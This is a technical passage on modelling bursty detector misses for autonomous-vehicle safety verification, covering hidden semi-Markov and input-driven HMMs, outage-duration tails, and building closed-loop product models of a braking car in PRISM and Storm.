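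*Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models* (2017) argues that if a fit ignores non-geometric dwell times, selection criteria tend to favour more states than really exist, and the extra states imitate the true durations. If the selected model for a detector log has three bad states with nearly identical miss rates, they probably describe the length of one kind of outage rather than three different kinds.

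### The hidden semi-Markov model

A hidden semi-Markov model replaces the constant leaving rate with an explicit distribution of dwell times. Pohle, Adam and Beumer (2021), in *Flexible estimation of the state dwell-time distribution in hidden semi-Markov models*, define it by a dwell-time distribution d_i for each condition i and a transition matrix with zeros on its diagonal. When the process enters condition i, it draws a dwell time n from d_i and stays for exactly n frames. The next condition is then drawn using the transition matrix. With only "good" and "bad", the next condition is always the other one, so d_G and d_B describe the whole process. The miss rates work as before, and if d_G and d_B are geometric, the model is an ordinary HMM.

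The forward recursion for an HMM advances one frame at a time. Here it has to advance by whole stays. Yu (2010), in *Hidden semi-Markov models*, a review of the field, gives the general form, which for two conditions becomes

```
a(t, j) = Σ a(t−n, other) · d_j(n) · e(j, x(t−n+1)) · … · e(j, x(t))     summed over n
```

where a(t, j) is the probability of all results up to frame t together with a stay in j that ends at t. Each term covers one possible length n for the latest stay. Baum–Welch still works, with fractional counts of whole stays in place of fractional counts of single transitions.

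The two ends of a track need care. If the last stay is unfinished, the log shows only that it lasted at least n frames, so the recursion uses P(D ≥ n) in place of d_j(n), as *Model-Based Clustering of Longitudinal Functional Data with Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2026) does. If the track begins in the middle of an outage, the first stay needs the distribution of the remaining time,

P(remaining = n) = P(D ≥ n) / mean of D,

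which counts the first frame of the track and assumes that the track begins at a typical moment. For the mixture this changes a lot. Long outages are 10% of all outages but contain 59% of the bad frames. (*Hidden Semi-Markov Models for Fully Functional Time Series* (2026) draws the same distinction between a state's share of visits and its share of time.) An outage that is under way at a randomly chosen moment will last another 41 frames on average, while a new one lasts 11.

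According to Yu, most of the literature assumes that the first stay begins with the first observation and the last stay ends with the last observation. This assumption does little harm in a long recording, but tracks in perception logs are short, so a model that used it would treat every long outage as lasting no longer than its track.

The extra freedom requires more computation. For K conditions and a longest dwell time of N frames, Yu gives roughly K² + KN + KN² operations per frame for the original method, and K² + KN for a later one that tracks the remaining time. With two conditions and N = 100, that is about 20,000 and 200 operations, compared with 4 for an HMM. All three are fast enough for logs of ordinary size.

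The amount of data is the tighter limit. A shifted Poisson distribution has one parameter per condition and a shifted negative binomial has two, but a free-form distribution has N − 1, here 99. A sample of 180 outages is too small to determine that many probabilities. *Inference in Hidden Markov Models with Explicit State Duration Distributions* (2012) notes that having to fix N in advance restricts the basic method to short sequences and short dwell times.

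Pohle and colleagues offer a compromise. They estimate the probabilities of the first R dwell times individually, attach a geometric tail beyond R, and subtract a penalty from the log-likelihood if neighbouring probabilities form a jagged curve. They tried this on 6,825 hourly positions of a muskox in Greenland, with three hidden behaviours (resting, foraging and travelling). They compared models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which charges for extra parameters and is lower for better models:

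| Model | Parameters | AIC above the best |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary HMM | 21 | 231 |
| Negative binomial durations | 24 | 103 |
| Free-form durations, no penalty | 48 | 5 |
| Free-form durations with penalty | about 33 | 0 |

The muskoxen's foraging most often lasted four hours, a pattern that a geometric distribution can't represent. An unlabelled sequence can therefore reveal the shape of hidden durations, but a muskox's step lengths and turning angles carry more information about its behaviour than a hit or a miss carries about glare. CRAN's *Penalised Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Hidden Semi-Markov Models* documents the muskox study's R package, which includes an output distribution for zeros and ones and so should be able to fit a sequence of hits and misses.

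### Returning to a finite Markov chain

A model checker for DTMCs can't use a semi-Markov condition directly, because the probability of leaving depends on how long the stay has lasted as well as on the current state. Splitting the bad condition into several states with the same miss rate solves this. The length of an outage is then the time the chain takes to leave this group of states, which has a phase-type distribution with the states as its phases. *A Non-convex Optimization Approach of Searching Algebraic Degree Phase-type Representations* (2024) notes that fewer phases mean shorter computing times. This matters even more in verification, where the number of phases multiplies the size of the product model.

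If an outage passes through k bad states one after another and leaves each with probability ρ per frame, its mean length is k/ρ and its variance is k(1 − ρ)/ρ². Outage lengths vary less than in a geometric distribution with the same mean, and no outage is shorter than k frames. A tunnel that takes 150 frames to cross on average, with a standard deviation of 15 because cars drive at different speeds, needs 60 states with ρ = 0.4. A tunnel that always takes exactly 150 frames needs 150 states with ρ = 1.

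Continuous-time models need more states than frame-based models to represent near-constant durations. *Dealing with Zero Density Using Piecewise Phase-type Approximation* (2014) shows that with k phases the variance of a delay of length s is at least s²/k, so a delay n times as long needs n² times as many phases to keep the same variance. With a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds, a 1-second delay takes 100 phases and a 4-second delay takes 1,600. A frame-based model at ten frames per second represents constant delays of 1 and 4 seconds exactly, with 10 and 40 states.

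**In parallel.** If an outage enters one of several bad states at random and stays there until it ends, the lengths vary more than in a geometric distribution. The mixture needs only two bad states:

```
             to good   to short   to long
from good    0.99      0.009      0.001
from short   0.20      0.80       0
from long    0.0152    0          0.9848
```

Yu notes that networks combining branches and chains of stages can represent a very broad class of distributions. For a driving log, a natural choice would be one branch for short flashes of glare and a chain of several stages for tunnels.

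**With an age counter.** The bad states are numbered 1 to R by the age of the outage. From age n the chain leaves with probability

c(n) = P(D = n) / P(D ≥ n)

and otherwise moves to age n + 1. The last state returns to itself, which gives the distribution a geometric tail. Langrock and Zucchini, in *Hidden Markov models with arbitrary state dwell-time distributions*, showed that a construction of this kind is exact for any distribution with a longest possible dwell time and arbitrarily accurate for the others. It also takes the measured leaving rates from the log without any curve fitting. The price is the number of states. The mixture's leaving rate takes about 40 frames to settle at its final value, so an age counter needs about 40 states for what two parallel states express exactly.

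| Arrangement | Bad states | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Single state | 1 | leaving rate constant with age |
| k stages in sequence | k | lengths that vary less than geometric |
| m kinds in parallel | m | lengths that vary more than geometric |
| Age counter up to R | R | any shape up to R frames |

If good spells need the same treatment, their states are added to those for bad spells. With 20 ages for the good condition and 40 for the bad one, the model has 60 states, not 800.

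A model can also draw the length at the start of an outage and count down. In a plain Markov chain this gives the same answers as an age counter with the same number of states. In a Markov decision process it doesn't, because the scheduler's choices can depend on the whole state, including the remaining time, so it could choose the worst action for an outage with 30 frames left. An age counter records only how long the outage has lasted, so the computed maximum is less pessimistic.

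### Outages longer than any in the log

Each of these constructions assumes something about outages too rare to appear in a log this short. If none of 180 outages lasted longer than a given length, the probability of a longer one could still be as high as 3/180, or 1.7%, at 95% confidence. The log gives no information about how much longer such an outage would last.

The tail is uncertain even when the log contains long outages. Suppose eight outages outlasted 50 frames and continued for another 66 frames on average. With only eight endings, the 95% interval for the leaving rate beyond 50 frames is about 0.0065 to 0.030. The probability that an outage outlasts 200 frames is then between 0.05% and 1.7%, assuming a constant leaving rate in the tail. If the leaving rate instead keeps falling in proportion to 1/n, as in a power law, a model that agrees with the mixture at 50 frames puts the probability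 of outlasting 1,000 frames at about one in 200, compared with about one in 43 million under the mixture.

Whether this matters depends on the horizon. For the braking car, with q the share of bad frames, the probability that all five frames fall in one outage is

q × (1 − [P(D ≥ 1) + P(D ≥ 2) + P(D ≥ 3) + P(D ≥ 4)] / mean of D).

The tail affects the result only through q and the mean. If outages never ended, the probability of five misses would be about 0.1 × 0.82⁵ = 0.037, less than 1.5 times the geometric model's 0.0256. For fourteen misses, the same upper bound is 0.0062, more than three times the geometric figure. Over a one-minute horizon, the result can depend on which tail is assumed.

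For long horizons, a cautious choice is to set the leaving rate of the last age state to zero, so that an outage longer than the reliable data cover lasts until the end of the run. If additional misses never help the system, this can only raise its failure probability. With this choice, the starting probabilities must come from the log, because in the long run the chain would always be in the bad condition.

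Physical knowledge can narrow the range further. The longest tunnel on a route has a known length, and an outage caused by sun glare ends by sunset. *Bayesian Nonparametric Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (Johnson and Willsky, 2013) describes models that accept such prior information about durations directly. Estimating the tail from another data set is riskier. *Large Scale Real-World Multi-Person Tracking* (2022) introduces PersonPath22, a collection of videos for tracking pedestrians, and reports that it has a higher proportion of medium-to-long occlusions than the established collections MOT17 and MOT20. A duration model fitted to either of those would probably underestimate how long people stay hidden in PersonPath22.

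## Error models driven by plant state and environment

Splitting the bad condition into phases changes how long outages last, but an outage is still as likely to begin at 20 metres as at 100, and in fog as in clear air, which isn't true of real detectors. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) found that fog density and the height of the sun affected detection more than the other weather variables it tested. In one clear-weather run, a moderate occlusion kept the average confidence of several detectors near zero over a substantial distance. Piazzoni and colleagues also list the object's size, speed, colour and position relative to the car as factors.

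Fixed transition probabilities average over all these influences. Suppose the braking car drives towards a low sun in 10% of frames, in long stretches, and the sun affects only the chance of entering an outage.

| | Low sun ahead | No low sun | Whole log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance p of entering an outage, per frame | 0.06 | 0.0064 | 0.01 |
| Share of bad frames | 40% | 6.7% | 10% |
| Probability of five misses | 0.102 | 0.017 | 0.0256 |

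Fitting a single value of p to the whole log gives 0.01, the value used so far. The resulting risk of 0.0256 is correct as an average over the log, but the risk on a westward evening commute is four times as high.

If outages begin mainly at long range, a value of p averaged over all distances is wrong for the last five frames of every approach, which are at short range and decide the outcome.

### Transition probabilities as functions of inputs

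In the mid-1990s Bengio and Frasconi, in *An Input Output HMM Architecture*, proposed a hidden Markov model whose transition probabilities depend on a measured input vector z(t). They gave each hidden state a small neural network that takes the current input and returns a probability for every possible next state. In the simplest version, each network is a linear function followed by a softmax, which turns any set of numbers into positive probabilities that add up to 1:

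```
T(i, j; z) = exp(η_ij) / Σ exp(η_ik)        summed over k
η_ij = β_ij0 + β_ij1·z1 + β_ij2·z2 + …      for j ≠ i,   and η_ii = 0
```

Only the differences between the η in a row matter, so one is fixed at zero. Statisticians call this model a non-homogeneous HMM, and *hmmTMB* (2022) describes an R package that fits it. A model with K conditions and n inputs has K(K − 1)(n + 1) transition coefficients, or ten for two conditions and four inputs.

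With two conditions, the softmax reduces to the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + exp(−η)). For the car in the table, η = −5.04 + 2.29·sun, where "sun" is 1 if a low sun is ahead and 0 otherwise. A low sun therefore multiplies the odds of entering an outage, p/(1 − p), by exp(2.29), or about ten.

Inputs can also affect the miss rates. *Bayesian Active Learning for Discrete Latent Variable Models* (2022) describes a neuroscience model in which the transition probabilities are fixed and the inputs affect a yes-or-no output in each hidden state. This structure suits misses caused by distance, because a distant pedestrian covers few pixels and the miss rate falls as soon as the car gets closer. Glare fits better as an input to the transitions, because it starts an outage that may continue after the car has turned away from the sun.

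When an input affects the transition probabilities, the share of bad frames lags behind changes in the input. Ecologists often compute the stationary distribution for each input value as if the input stayed at that value. Vienken, Koslik and Langrock (2025) showed in *Inference on state occupancy in covariate-driven hidden Markov models* that this shortcut can be badly biased if the input changes quickly.

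The same bias affects the braking car. Suppose p is 0.0064 at 40 metres, its odds rise by 3% per metre beyond that, and the car covers 2 metres per frame. If the last five frames begin at 48 metres, the shortcut p/(p + r) gives an 8% chance that the condition is bad there. For a car that has driven in from 100 metres, the actual chance is 14%, because some outages that began farther away are still going on. This raises the probability of five misses to 0.035, from the 0.021 that the shortcut gives. The calculation should therefore start well before the critical frames and multiply the transition matrices along the approach.

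### How training changes

The forward and backward recursions are unchanged, except that each step uses the transition matrix for that frame's inputs. They again give the fractional counts w and u.

The update for p has no closed formula any more. For two conditions, the algorithm has to find the coefficients that maximise

Σ [u(t, G, B)·log p(z) + u(t, G, G)·log(1 − p(z))], with z = z(t+1), summed over frames.

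This is a logistic regression with fractional outcomes. Its gradient is the sum of (u(t, G, B) − w(t, G)·p(z))·z, so at the maximum the predicted outage starts match the inferred ones, both in total and when weighted by each input. Bengio and Frasconi note that each pass needs only to increase the regression's objective, for instance by a gradient step, though convergence may be slower. The likelihood can also be maximised numerically, without fractional counts, because it keeps its structure when the transitions depend on inputs. *A copula-based multivariate hidden Markov model for modelling momentum in football* (2020) does this with several sets of starting values.

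Bengio and Frasconi also give a closed formula for inputs that take only a few values. Each value then has its own row of transition probabilities, and the Baum–Welch update for that row uses only the frames with that value. This case matters most for model checking, which needs a finite table.

Local maxima remain a problem. Bengio and Frasconi trained their model to recognise seven simple formal languages, using 20 random starts for each setting. For two of the languages, only 2 of the 20 runs learned to classify all the training strings.

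In the fixed model, the transition matrix over a gap of D frames was a power of one matrix. It is now a product of D different matrices, so the fit also needs the inputs for the unlabelled frames. For the same reason, taking an n-th root no longer converts a model fitted at two labels per second to the controller's frame rate. The remedy is again to interpolate between labels and fit at the controller's rate.

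### The Volvo and Zenuity study

In an early application to driving, *Statistical Sensor Modelling for Autonomous Driving Using Autoregressive Input-Output HMMs* (Listo Zec, Mohammadiha and Schliep, 2018) models the errors of a production sensor system from Volvo Cars that combines radar and camera. The test cars also carried a high-resolution lidar as the reference. The paper models the longitudinal position error, which is the sensor system's value for an object's position along the road minus the lidar's value.

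The data came from country roads and motorways in Europe. After matching objects between the two systems, the researchers had about 12,000 error series for training and 2,000 for validation, each for one tracked object. They compared three models, all with four hidden states:

- a plain HMM, with fixed transitions and a mixture of Gaussian distributions as the output of each state
- an autoregressive HMM with fixed transitions, in which the error also depends directly on the previous error and on the inputs
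- an autoregressive HMM with input-driven transitions, in which the inputs affect both the error and the softmax transition probabilities.

In both autoregressive models, the error in state i has a Gaussian distribution with mean

μ_i·(1 + a_i·X(t) + b_i·Y(t−1)),

where X(t) is the input vector and Y(t−1) is the previous error. The researchers chose five inputs, partly by a feature-importance analysis and partly by intuition. All five came from the lidar readings and included the object's length, the car's own speed and the angle to the object. They trained several models of each type from random starting points. For the softmax coefficients they replaced the line search used in earlier work with Adam, a standard gradient method for neural networks, and training became 30 times faster.

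Listo Zec and colleagues evaluated the model using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares two histograms and is zero if they are identical. They applied it to the errors and to their first differences, the changes from one time step to the next. They also reported the log-likelihood and the root mean squared error (RMSE) between each real series and 100 random series from the model.

| Measure | Plain HMM | Autoregressive, fixed transitions | Autoregressive, input-driven |
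|---|---|---|---|
| Distance for errors (lower is better) | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Distance for first differences (lower is better) | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Log-likelihood, ×10⁴ (higher is better) | 5.8 | 11.3 | 10.3 |
| Average RMSE (lower is better) | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

Listo Zec and colleagues concluded that the input-driven model was the best of the three. It scored best on the overall distribution of errors and on RMSE, but the fixed-transition model scored best on first differences and on likelihood. These measures differ in how much they reveal about bursts.

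The distance for errors does not depend on time order, which is why the plain HMM does well on it despite having the worst score for first differences. RMSE is a poor measure for random models because a model that varies too little can score better than a perfect one. If the real error varies around its mean with standard deviation σ, independent samples from a perfect model have an RMSE of about 1.4σ, while a flat line at the mean has an RMSE of only σ. Likelihood is the most relevant of the four measures for bursts because it depends on the whole sequence. On likelihood, the fixed-transition model leads by 10,000, or about five units per validation series.

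This lead is surprising because the input-driven model has a constant among its inputs, so it could match the fixed one by setting its other transition coefficients to zero. Its lower score suggests that it overfitted or stopped at a poor local maximum. The study strongly supports autoregression but only weakly supports input-driven transitions. Listo Zec's master's thesis, *Probabilistic Modelling of Sensors in Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), had gone further, claiming that conditioning on the previous error was not enough and that input-driven transitions were an important part of the model.

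The study also omits misses, because an object has a position error only while the sensor detects it. An equivalent model for misses would let the miss rate depend on the latent condition, the inputs and whether the previous frame was a miss. Storing the previous result doubles the number of detector states in a product model. A model of position errors would have to store the previous error itself, divided into enough classes to reach the required accuracy.

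Nobody outside the companies can rerun the comparison, because the data are private. Five of the nine sensor-error studies in Piazzoni and colleagues' 2023 survey table used private data. Later work has mostly used other methods. Arnelid, Listo Zec and Mohammadiha switched to neural generative models, Piazzoni and colleagues fitted a separate detection chain for each cell around the car, and *EMPERROR* conditions errors on the whole scene.

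Some recent evidence for input-driven switching comes from the related problem of predicting where other road users will go. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) reports that prediction errors alternate between a low-risk mode and a persistent high-risk mode, in three driving datasets and with two kinds of predictor. Abrupt manoeuvres such as cut-ins typically trigger the high-risk mode. A traffic model could supply these manoeuvres as inputs to the error model.

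### Inputs that the product model lacks

Distance and speed are already part of the plant state, so the product model can look up p and r for their current values without any extra states. This also restores the feedback from controller to detector that constant parameters leave out.

Weather and lighting are separate from the plant state, because nothing in the plant determines them. The patent application *Performance Testing for Robotic Systems* (Redford et al., 2022) makes a similar separation. Its error distribution p(e | t, c) depends on the true scene t and separately on "confounders" c.

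The simplest treatment is to fix the missing input and compute one failure probability for each value, as in the table for the low sun. This works if the input stays constant throughout a run.

If the input changes during a run, it can have a Markov process of its own. Let W(w, w') be the probability that the weather changes from w to w' in one frame. The combined chain then moves from weather w and condition i to weather w' and condition j with probability

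W(w, w')·T(i, j; w').

With two kinds of weather and two conditions, the model has four states. How quickly the weather changes matters as much as the long-run share of time spent in each kind. In steady low sun, 40% of frames are bad. If the sun flashes between buildings for five frames in every fifty, only 19% of the frames in those flashes are bad, because an outage often hasn't had time to begin. Detector logs are a poor source for estimating W, since half an hour of driving may contain only one kind of weather, but weather records, maps and the position of the sun can help.

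Where no such data exist, the model can leave the input to the scheduler as a free choice. The maximum failure probability then covers every possible weather sequence, but it may be far too pessimistic. Suppose drizzle causes rare, long outages and broken sunlight causes frequent, short ones, with the same 10% share of bad frames:

| Weather | p | r | Probability of five misses |
|---|---|---|---|
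| Drizzle throughout | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.031 |
| Broken sunlight throughout | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.006 |
| Free choice in every frame | 0.04 or 0.005 | 0.36 or 0.045 | 0.145 |

Because the scheduler's choices can depend on the latent condition, it chooses sunlight while the condition is good, to start an outage quickly, and drizzle once the outage has begun, to prolong it. Real weather does not respond to the latent condition in this way, and the resulting risk is nearly five times the risk in drizzle. If the scheduler can choose only once, at the start, the maximum risk falls to 0.031. Watson and colleagues use an approach between these two, bounding the risk for any order of bright and dark lighting but holding each condition for 20 time steps.

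### Converting the model to a finite table

A model checker needs a probability, or an interval of probabilities, for each transition. The fitted softmax gives a probability for every exact distance, but the product model records only which grid cell the car is in. The first step in converting the softmax into probabilities or intervals for the grid cells is to divide each input into bins. If an input is part of the plant state, its bins use the same boundaries as the plant's grid.

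The next step is to find the range of each transition probability for each combination of bins. If an input has coefficient β and its bin has width h, the odds of a transition vary within the bin by a factor of at most exp(|β|·h). For several inputs, the exponents |β|·h add up. With a distance coefficient of 0.03 per metre, the odds vary by a factor of 1.35 within a 10-metre bin. In the bin from 40 to 50 metres without low sun, p lies between 0.0064 and 0.0087. With 2-metre bins, the factor falls to 1.06, but there are five times as many distance cells.

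With two conditions and a linear η, each probability is monotonic in every input, so its extremes are at the corners of the cell. Checking the corners is not enough for three or more conditions, because the probability of moving to a moderately bad condition can peak inside the cell. A safe upper bound then uses the largest value of the numerator in the cell and the smallest values of the other terms in the denominator.

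The model can include the ranges as intervals, which makes it an interval Markov decision process (IMDP). If additional misses never help the system, a cautious alternative is to use the highest p and the lowest r in each cell, so that the error probabilities need no intervals.

The number of parameters depends on whether the fit comes before or after the binning. Take eight distance bins, three speeds, three angles and low sun or not:

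| | Cells | Fitted transition parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax fitted first, then tabulated | 144 | 10 |
| Separate p and r for each cell | 144 | 288 |

The model checker reads a table of 288 numbers whether they come from a softmax or from fitting each cell separately. But the earlier log of 20,000 frames contains about 180 outages, or 1.25 per cell, which is far too few for separate fits. The softmax avoids this problem by assuming that the log-odds change linearly with each input. If they don't, for instance because outages are common both very near and very far away, the bounds within each bin are also wrong, because they only cover variation that the softmax can express. Adding a squared term or fitting a few wide bins separately is a simple way to check this assumption.

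Grids grow quickly even without a latent condition. In a benchmark where a car must climb a hill, Peper and colleagues divide position into 37 bins, speed into 29 and position error into 11. This gives 1,073 cells of position and speed, each with 11 error probabilities, or 11,803 probabilities in total. They warn that some cells may contain only a few data points.

### Logs recorded under another controller

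Engineers often want to verify a controller before it has driven anywhere, so they use logs from a human driver or an older controller. Piazzoni and colleagues, for example, ran Apollo's perception software on recordings of drives that Apollo hadn't controlled. Peper and colleagues avoid this mismatch between controllers by collecting data from runs of the system they verify, with its own controller. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) similarly notes that data from a fleet with older sensors help to model traffic scenarios but aren't sufficient to predict the safety of a system with new sensors.

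A log from a cautious driver may contain no fast approaches at short range. A separate fit for each cell then has no data for those cases, and smoothing fills the gap with the average of neighbouring cells. The softmax instead extrapolates from the speeds in the log. If the estimated speed coefficient is 0.05 per metre per second, with a standard error of 0.05, then a range of two standard errors either way is wide. For a car 10 metres per second faster than those in the log, the odds of entering an outage could be 0.6 to 4.5 times the logged value, even if the linear form is right.

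The fitted dependence can also be wrong in cells with plenty of data. Suppose a bend hides the obstacle until five frames before it is too late to brake, and the logged cars brake at the first detection. An engineer tabulates misses by distance and speed. If a car is still at full speed in the last frame, its detector has already missed four times, so the miss rate in that cell is 0.746, not 0.1. Multiplying the miss rates of the five full-speed cells gives 0.0256, the correct risk for this controller. The product is correct even though the table contains no latent condition, because the car's speed indicates whether the detector has missed in every frame so far.

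Suppose a new controller brakes only after two detections, to reduce false alarms. It fails if the five frames contain at most one detection. The table gives this probability as 0.30, five times the true value of 0.060, because under the new controller a car at full speed may already have had a detection.

A hidden-state model fitted to whole tracks handles this case correctly. The old controller's commands depended only on detector outputs that are in the log, so its factor in the likelihood doesn't contain p, r or the miss rates. This isn't true of a human driver, who can see the glare. Suppose drivers go slowly in 90% of the frames with low sun and 10% of the others, and that outages depend only on the sun, which the log doesn't record. A fit with speed as its input gives p = 0.027 for slow cars and 0.007 for fast ones, which wrongly implies that driving fast makes outages less likely.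 If a new controller keeps driving fast in low sun, the true p there is 0.06, almost nine times the fitted 0.007.

Recording the sun as an input would remove this error, but drivers may notice other causes that are not logged. Collecting data at deliberately varied speeds is a better safeguard, because speed then no longer depends on what the driver sees.

Engineers can check the effect of empty cells more directly by marking every cell with too little data and having the model checker compute the probability that the new controller either fails or enters a marked cell. This probability is an upper bound on the failure probability, whatever the detector does in the marked cells. If the bound is too high to be useful, engineers can collect more data in the marked cells that contribute most to it.

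## Building the closed-loop model in PRISM and Storm

A fitted error model consists of a transition matrix T for the latent condition and a table of detector outputs for each condition. To get a failure probability, an engineer combines the error model with the controller and the plant in a single Markov chain, called the product model, and runs a model checker on it.

### One frame of the product model

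A state of the product model is a triple (s, i, m). Here s is the plant state, i is the latent condition and m is whatever the controller remembers, such as the number of detections in a row. Each frame consists of four moves:

1. The latent condition moves from i to j with probability T(i, j).
2. The detector returns the output y with probability α_j(s, y), which comes from the table for condition j.
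3. The controller updates its memory to m' = μ(m, y) and issues the command π(m').
4. The plant moves to s' = f(s, π(m')).

Multiplying the probabilities and adding up all the outputs with the same consequences gives the transition formula:

The closed-loop model moves from (s, i, m) to (s', j, m') with probability P((s, i, m), (s', j, m')) = T(i, j) · Σ α_j(s, y), where the sum is over the outputs y for which μ(m, y) = m' and f(s, π(m')) = s'.

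With only one condition and a controller that remembers only the latest output, this is the chain built from a confusion matrix. If the fitted transitions depend on distance or speed, T(i, j; s) replaces T(i, j). If the plant is itself random, the formula gains a factor η(s, u, s') for the probability that command u takes the plant from s to s'. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) has such a factor in its product model. Its order of steps differs only because each frame begins with the plant's move, and the perception output then depends on the new plant state.

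### The braking car in PRISM

So far the braking car has stopped after a single detection, which means that it also stops for every false alarm. Suppose its designers now require two consecutive detections and give the car ten frames in which to get them. The latent condition and the miss rates stay the same. In PRISM's language the product model is:

```
dtmc

const double p  = 0.01;   // good condition turns bad
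const double r  = 0.09;   // bad condition turns good
const double mG = 0.02;   // miss rate, good condition
const double mB = 0.82;   // miss rate, bad condition

module turn               // fixes the order of the four moves
  t : [0..3] init 0;
  [condition] t=0 & k>0 -> (t'=1);
  [detect]    t=1 -> (t'=2);
  [control]   t=2 -> (t'=3);
  [drive]     t=3 -> (t'=0);
endmodule

module latent
  c : [0..2] init 2;      // 0 good, 1 bad, 2 not drawn yet
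  [condition] c=2 -> r/(p+r):(c'=0) + p/(p+r):(c'=1);
  [condition] c=0 -> 1-p:(c'=0) + p:(c'=1);
  [condition] c=1 -> r:(c'=0) + 1-r:(c'=1);
endmodule

module detector
  y : [0..1] init 0;      // 1 = obstacle reported
  [detect] c=0 -> mG:(y'=0) + 1-mG:(y'=1);
  [detect] c=1 -> mB:(y'=0) + 1-mB:(y'=1);
endmodule

module controller         // no guard here mentions c
  h : [0..2] init 0;      // detections in a row
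  [control] y=0 -> (h'=0);
  [control] y=1 -> (h'=min(h+1,2));
endmodule

module plant
  k : [0..10] init 10;    // frames left
  [drive] h<2 & k>0 -> (k'=k-1);
  [] h=2 | k=0 -> true;   // braking or too late: run over
endmodule

label "late" = (k=0);
```

Each command has an action name in square brackets, a guard that determines when it applies, and one or more updates with their probabilities. A prime marks a variable's new value. According to the PRISM manual, a module can read every variable but can write only to its own. Commands with the same action name in different modules execute together, and their probabilities multiply. The module "turn" takes part in all four moves, so they happen in the right order.

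Without this module, the model would still run but would be wrong. If several commands are enabled in the same state of a DTMC, PRISM chooses among them with equal probability, so the car could drive for three frames without any detector output. Updates also use the old values of the variables, so if the condition and the detector were updated in the same step, the output would depend on the condition in the previous frame.

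The variable c starts at 2, meaning "not drawn yet", so that the chain has a single initial state. The first transition then sets c to good with probability 0.9 or bad with probability 0.1, matching their long-run shares.

The query is

```
P=? [ F "late" ]
```

The query needs no step bound because k already counts the frames. The failure probability is 0.0396, or about one failure in 25 approaches. Setting p to 0.1 and r to 0.9 in the same file gives the independent error model with the same average miss rate, and the failure probability drops to 0.000063, or about one in 16,000. Assuming independence understates the risk by a factor of about 630.

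The car fails with probability 0.36 if the condition is bad in the first frame and 0.0037 if it is good. Even the lower figure is about 60 times the probability under independence, because an outage may begin within the ten frames.

Storm, a second model checker, can run the same file using the option `--prism`, as in the examples on the Storm website. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) lists a Python interface and several other input languages, including Jani. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) provide a tutorial on building and checking models from Python. Python suits fitted error models because a script can write the table for each distance cell directly into the model.

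### Verifying a controller and designing one

The product model includes the latent condition as an ordinary variable, but the controller cannot observe it. In the transition formula, μ and π depend on the detector's output and the controller's memory, but not on i. In the listing, none of the controller's guards uses c. Because the chain contains no choices, the computation averages over the possible conditions, weighted by their probabilities. Verifying a fixed controller therefore needs only an ordinary Markov chain.

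PRISM's language does not enforce this separation, because any module may read c. If someone added a command that brakes whenever c is 1, PRISM would report a failure probability of about 0.000000016 without any warning. Checking the controller's guards for forbidden variables takes a minute and is worth doing for every model.

Verification also needs no special model when a coarse grid leaves some choices to a scheduler. The scheduler's choices can depend on the hidden state c, so the maximum failure probability may be too high, but it is still an upper bound.

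When engineers instead want the tool to find the controller, the scheduler makes the controller's choices, and in an ordinary MDP it can base them on the true state. Suppose the model includes empty roads and roads with an obstacle, and the aim is to avoid both late and needless braking. The best scheduler brakes exactly when there is an obstacle. It never fails or brakes needlessly, but no real car can carry out this policy. Limiting the actions to those that suit the detector's output doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, the permitted actions depend only on a set of estimated states, but the MDP's scheduler can still choose among them according to the true state.

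A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) removes this advantage. It adds an observation to every state, and a policy may depend only on past observations and actions. This history matters only through the belief, which is the probability of each hidden state given that history. The forward recursion used for fitting also computes the belief.

The drawback is that beliefs are continuous. With two possible outputs per frame, there are 1,024 output histories after ten frames and 2⁶⁰⁰ after a minute at ten frames per second. Nearly every history can lead to a different belief, so solvers work with a finite selection of beliefs and return lower and upper bounds on the best achievable probability. Without a limit on the horizon, no algorithm can solve every such problem exactly.

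Both tools have some support for POMDPs. In PRISM's *Partially Observable Models*, a model begins with the keyword `pomdp` and lists the variables that the policy may use. For the braking car this would be

```
observables t, y, h, k endobservables
```

which leaves c hidden. To turn the file into a design problem, one would also replace the controller's fixed rule with alternative commands, such as "brake" and "wait".

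PRISM computes minimum and maximum probabilities of reaching a target, with or without a condition that must hold on the way, and expected rewards until the target is reached. The computation must start from a single state, and the target must be observable. "Late" is observable because it depends only on k. A collision with an obstacle whose presence is hidden is not, but the model can record the outcome in an observable variable once the run is over, when the information can no longer help the policy.

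*Artifact for Paper* (Bork, Katoen and Quatmann, 2021) provides code for Storm that under-approximates expected total rewards in POMDPs, along with the models used to compare it with PRISM. When the aim is to maximise the reward, some policy can reach the under-approximated value.

If the possible controllers are few, it is simpler to verify each one. Suppose that the detector reports a non-existent obstacle in 1% of frames on an empty road, independently from frame to frame. The designers can then compare three braking rules over ten frames:

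| Detections in a row before braking | Late, burst model | Late, independent misses | Needless braking on an empty road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0059 | 0.0000000001 | 0.096 |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 0.000063 | 0.0009 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 0.0052 | 0.000008 |

Waiting for a second detection appears to add almost no risk of late braking when misses are independent, but when misses come in bursts it raises that risk nearly sevenfold, to about 4%. The table treats false alarms as independent, which makes the stricter rules look better than they are.

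### How large the model becomes

PRISM would find 213 reachable states in the listing, compared with 88 without the latent condition. The condition nearly doubles the 88 states, and its separate move adds another 38.

Most of the 213 are intermediate steps within a frame. If each transition covers a whole frame, as in the formula, 39 states are enough. They are the start, four combinations of condition and previous output after each of the first nine frames, "braking" and "late". Here the miss rates don't depend on distance, so even the frame counter is unnecessary. A chain with six states (the start, the four combinations and "braking") gives the same answer to the query

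```
P=? [ G<=10 !"braking" ]
```

which is the probability that the car doesn't brake within ten frames.

The number of states is at most the number of plant states times the number of conditions times the number of memory values. This is rarely a problem for a single object. A duration counter with 60 phases makes the model much larger because it multiplies the plant's states by 60 instead of 2. A controller that stores its last eight outputs also enlarges the model, since those outputs can take 256 different values.

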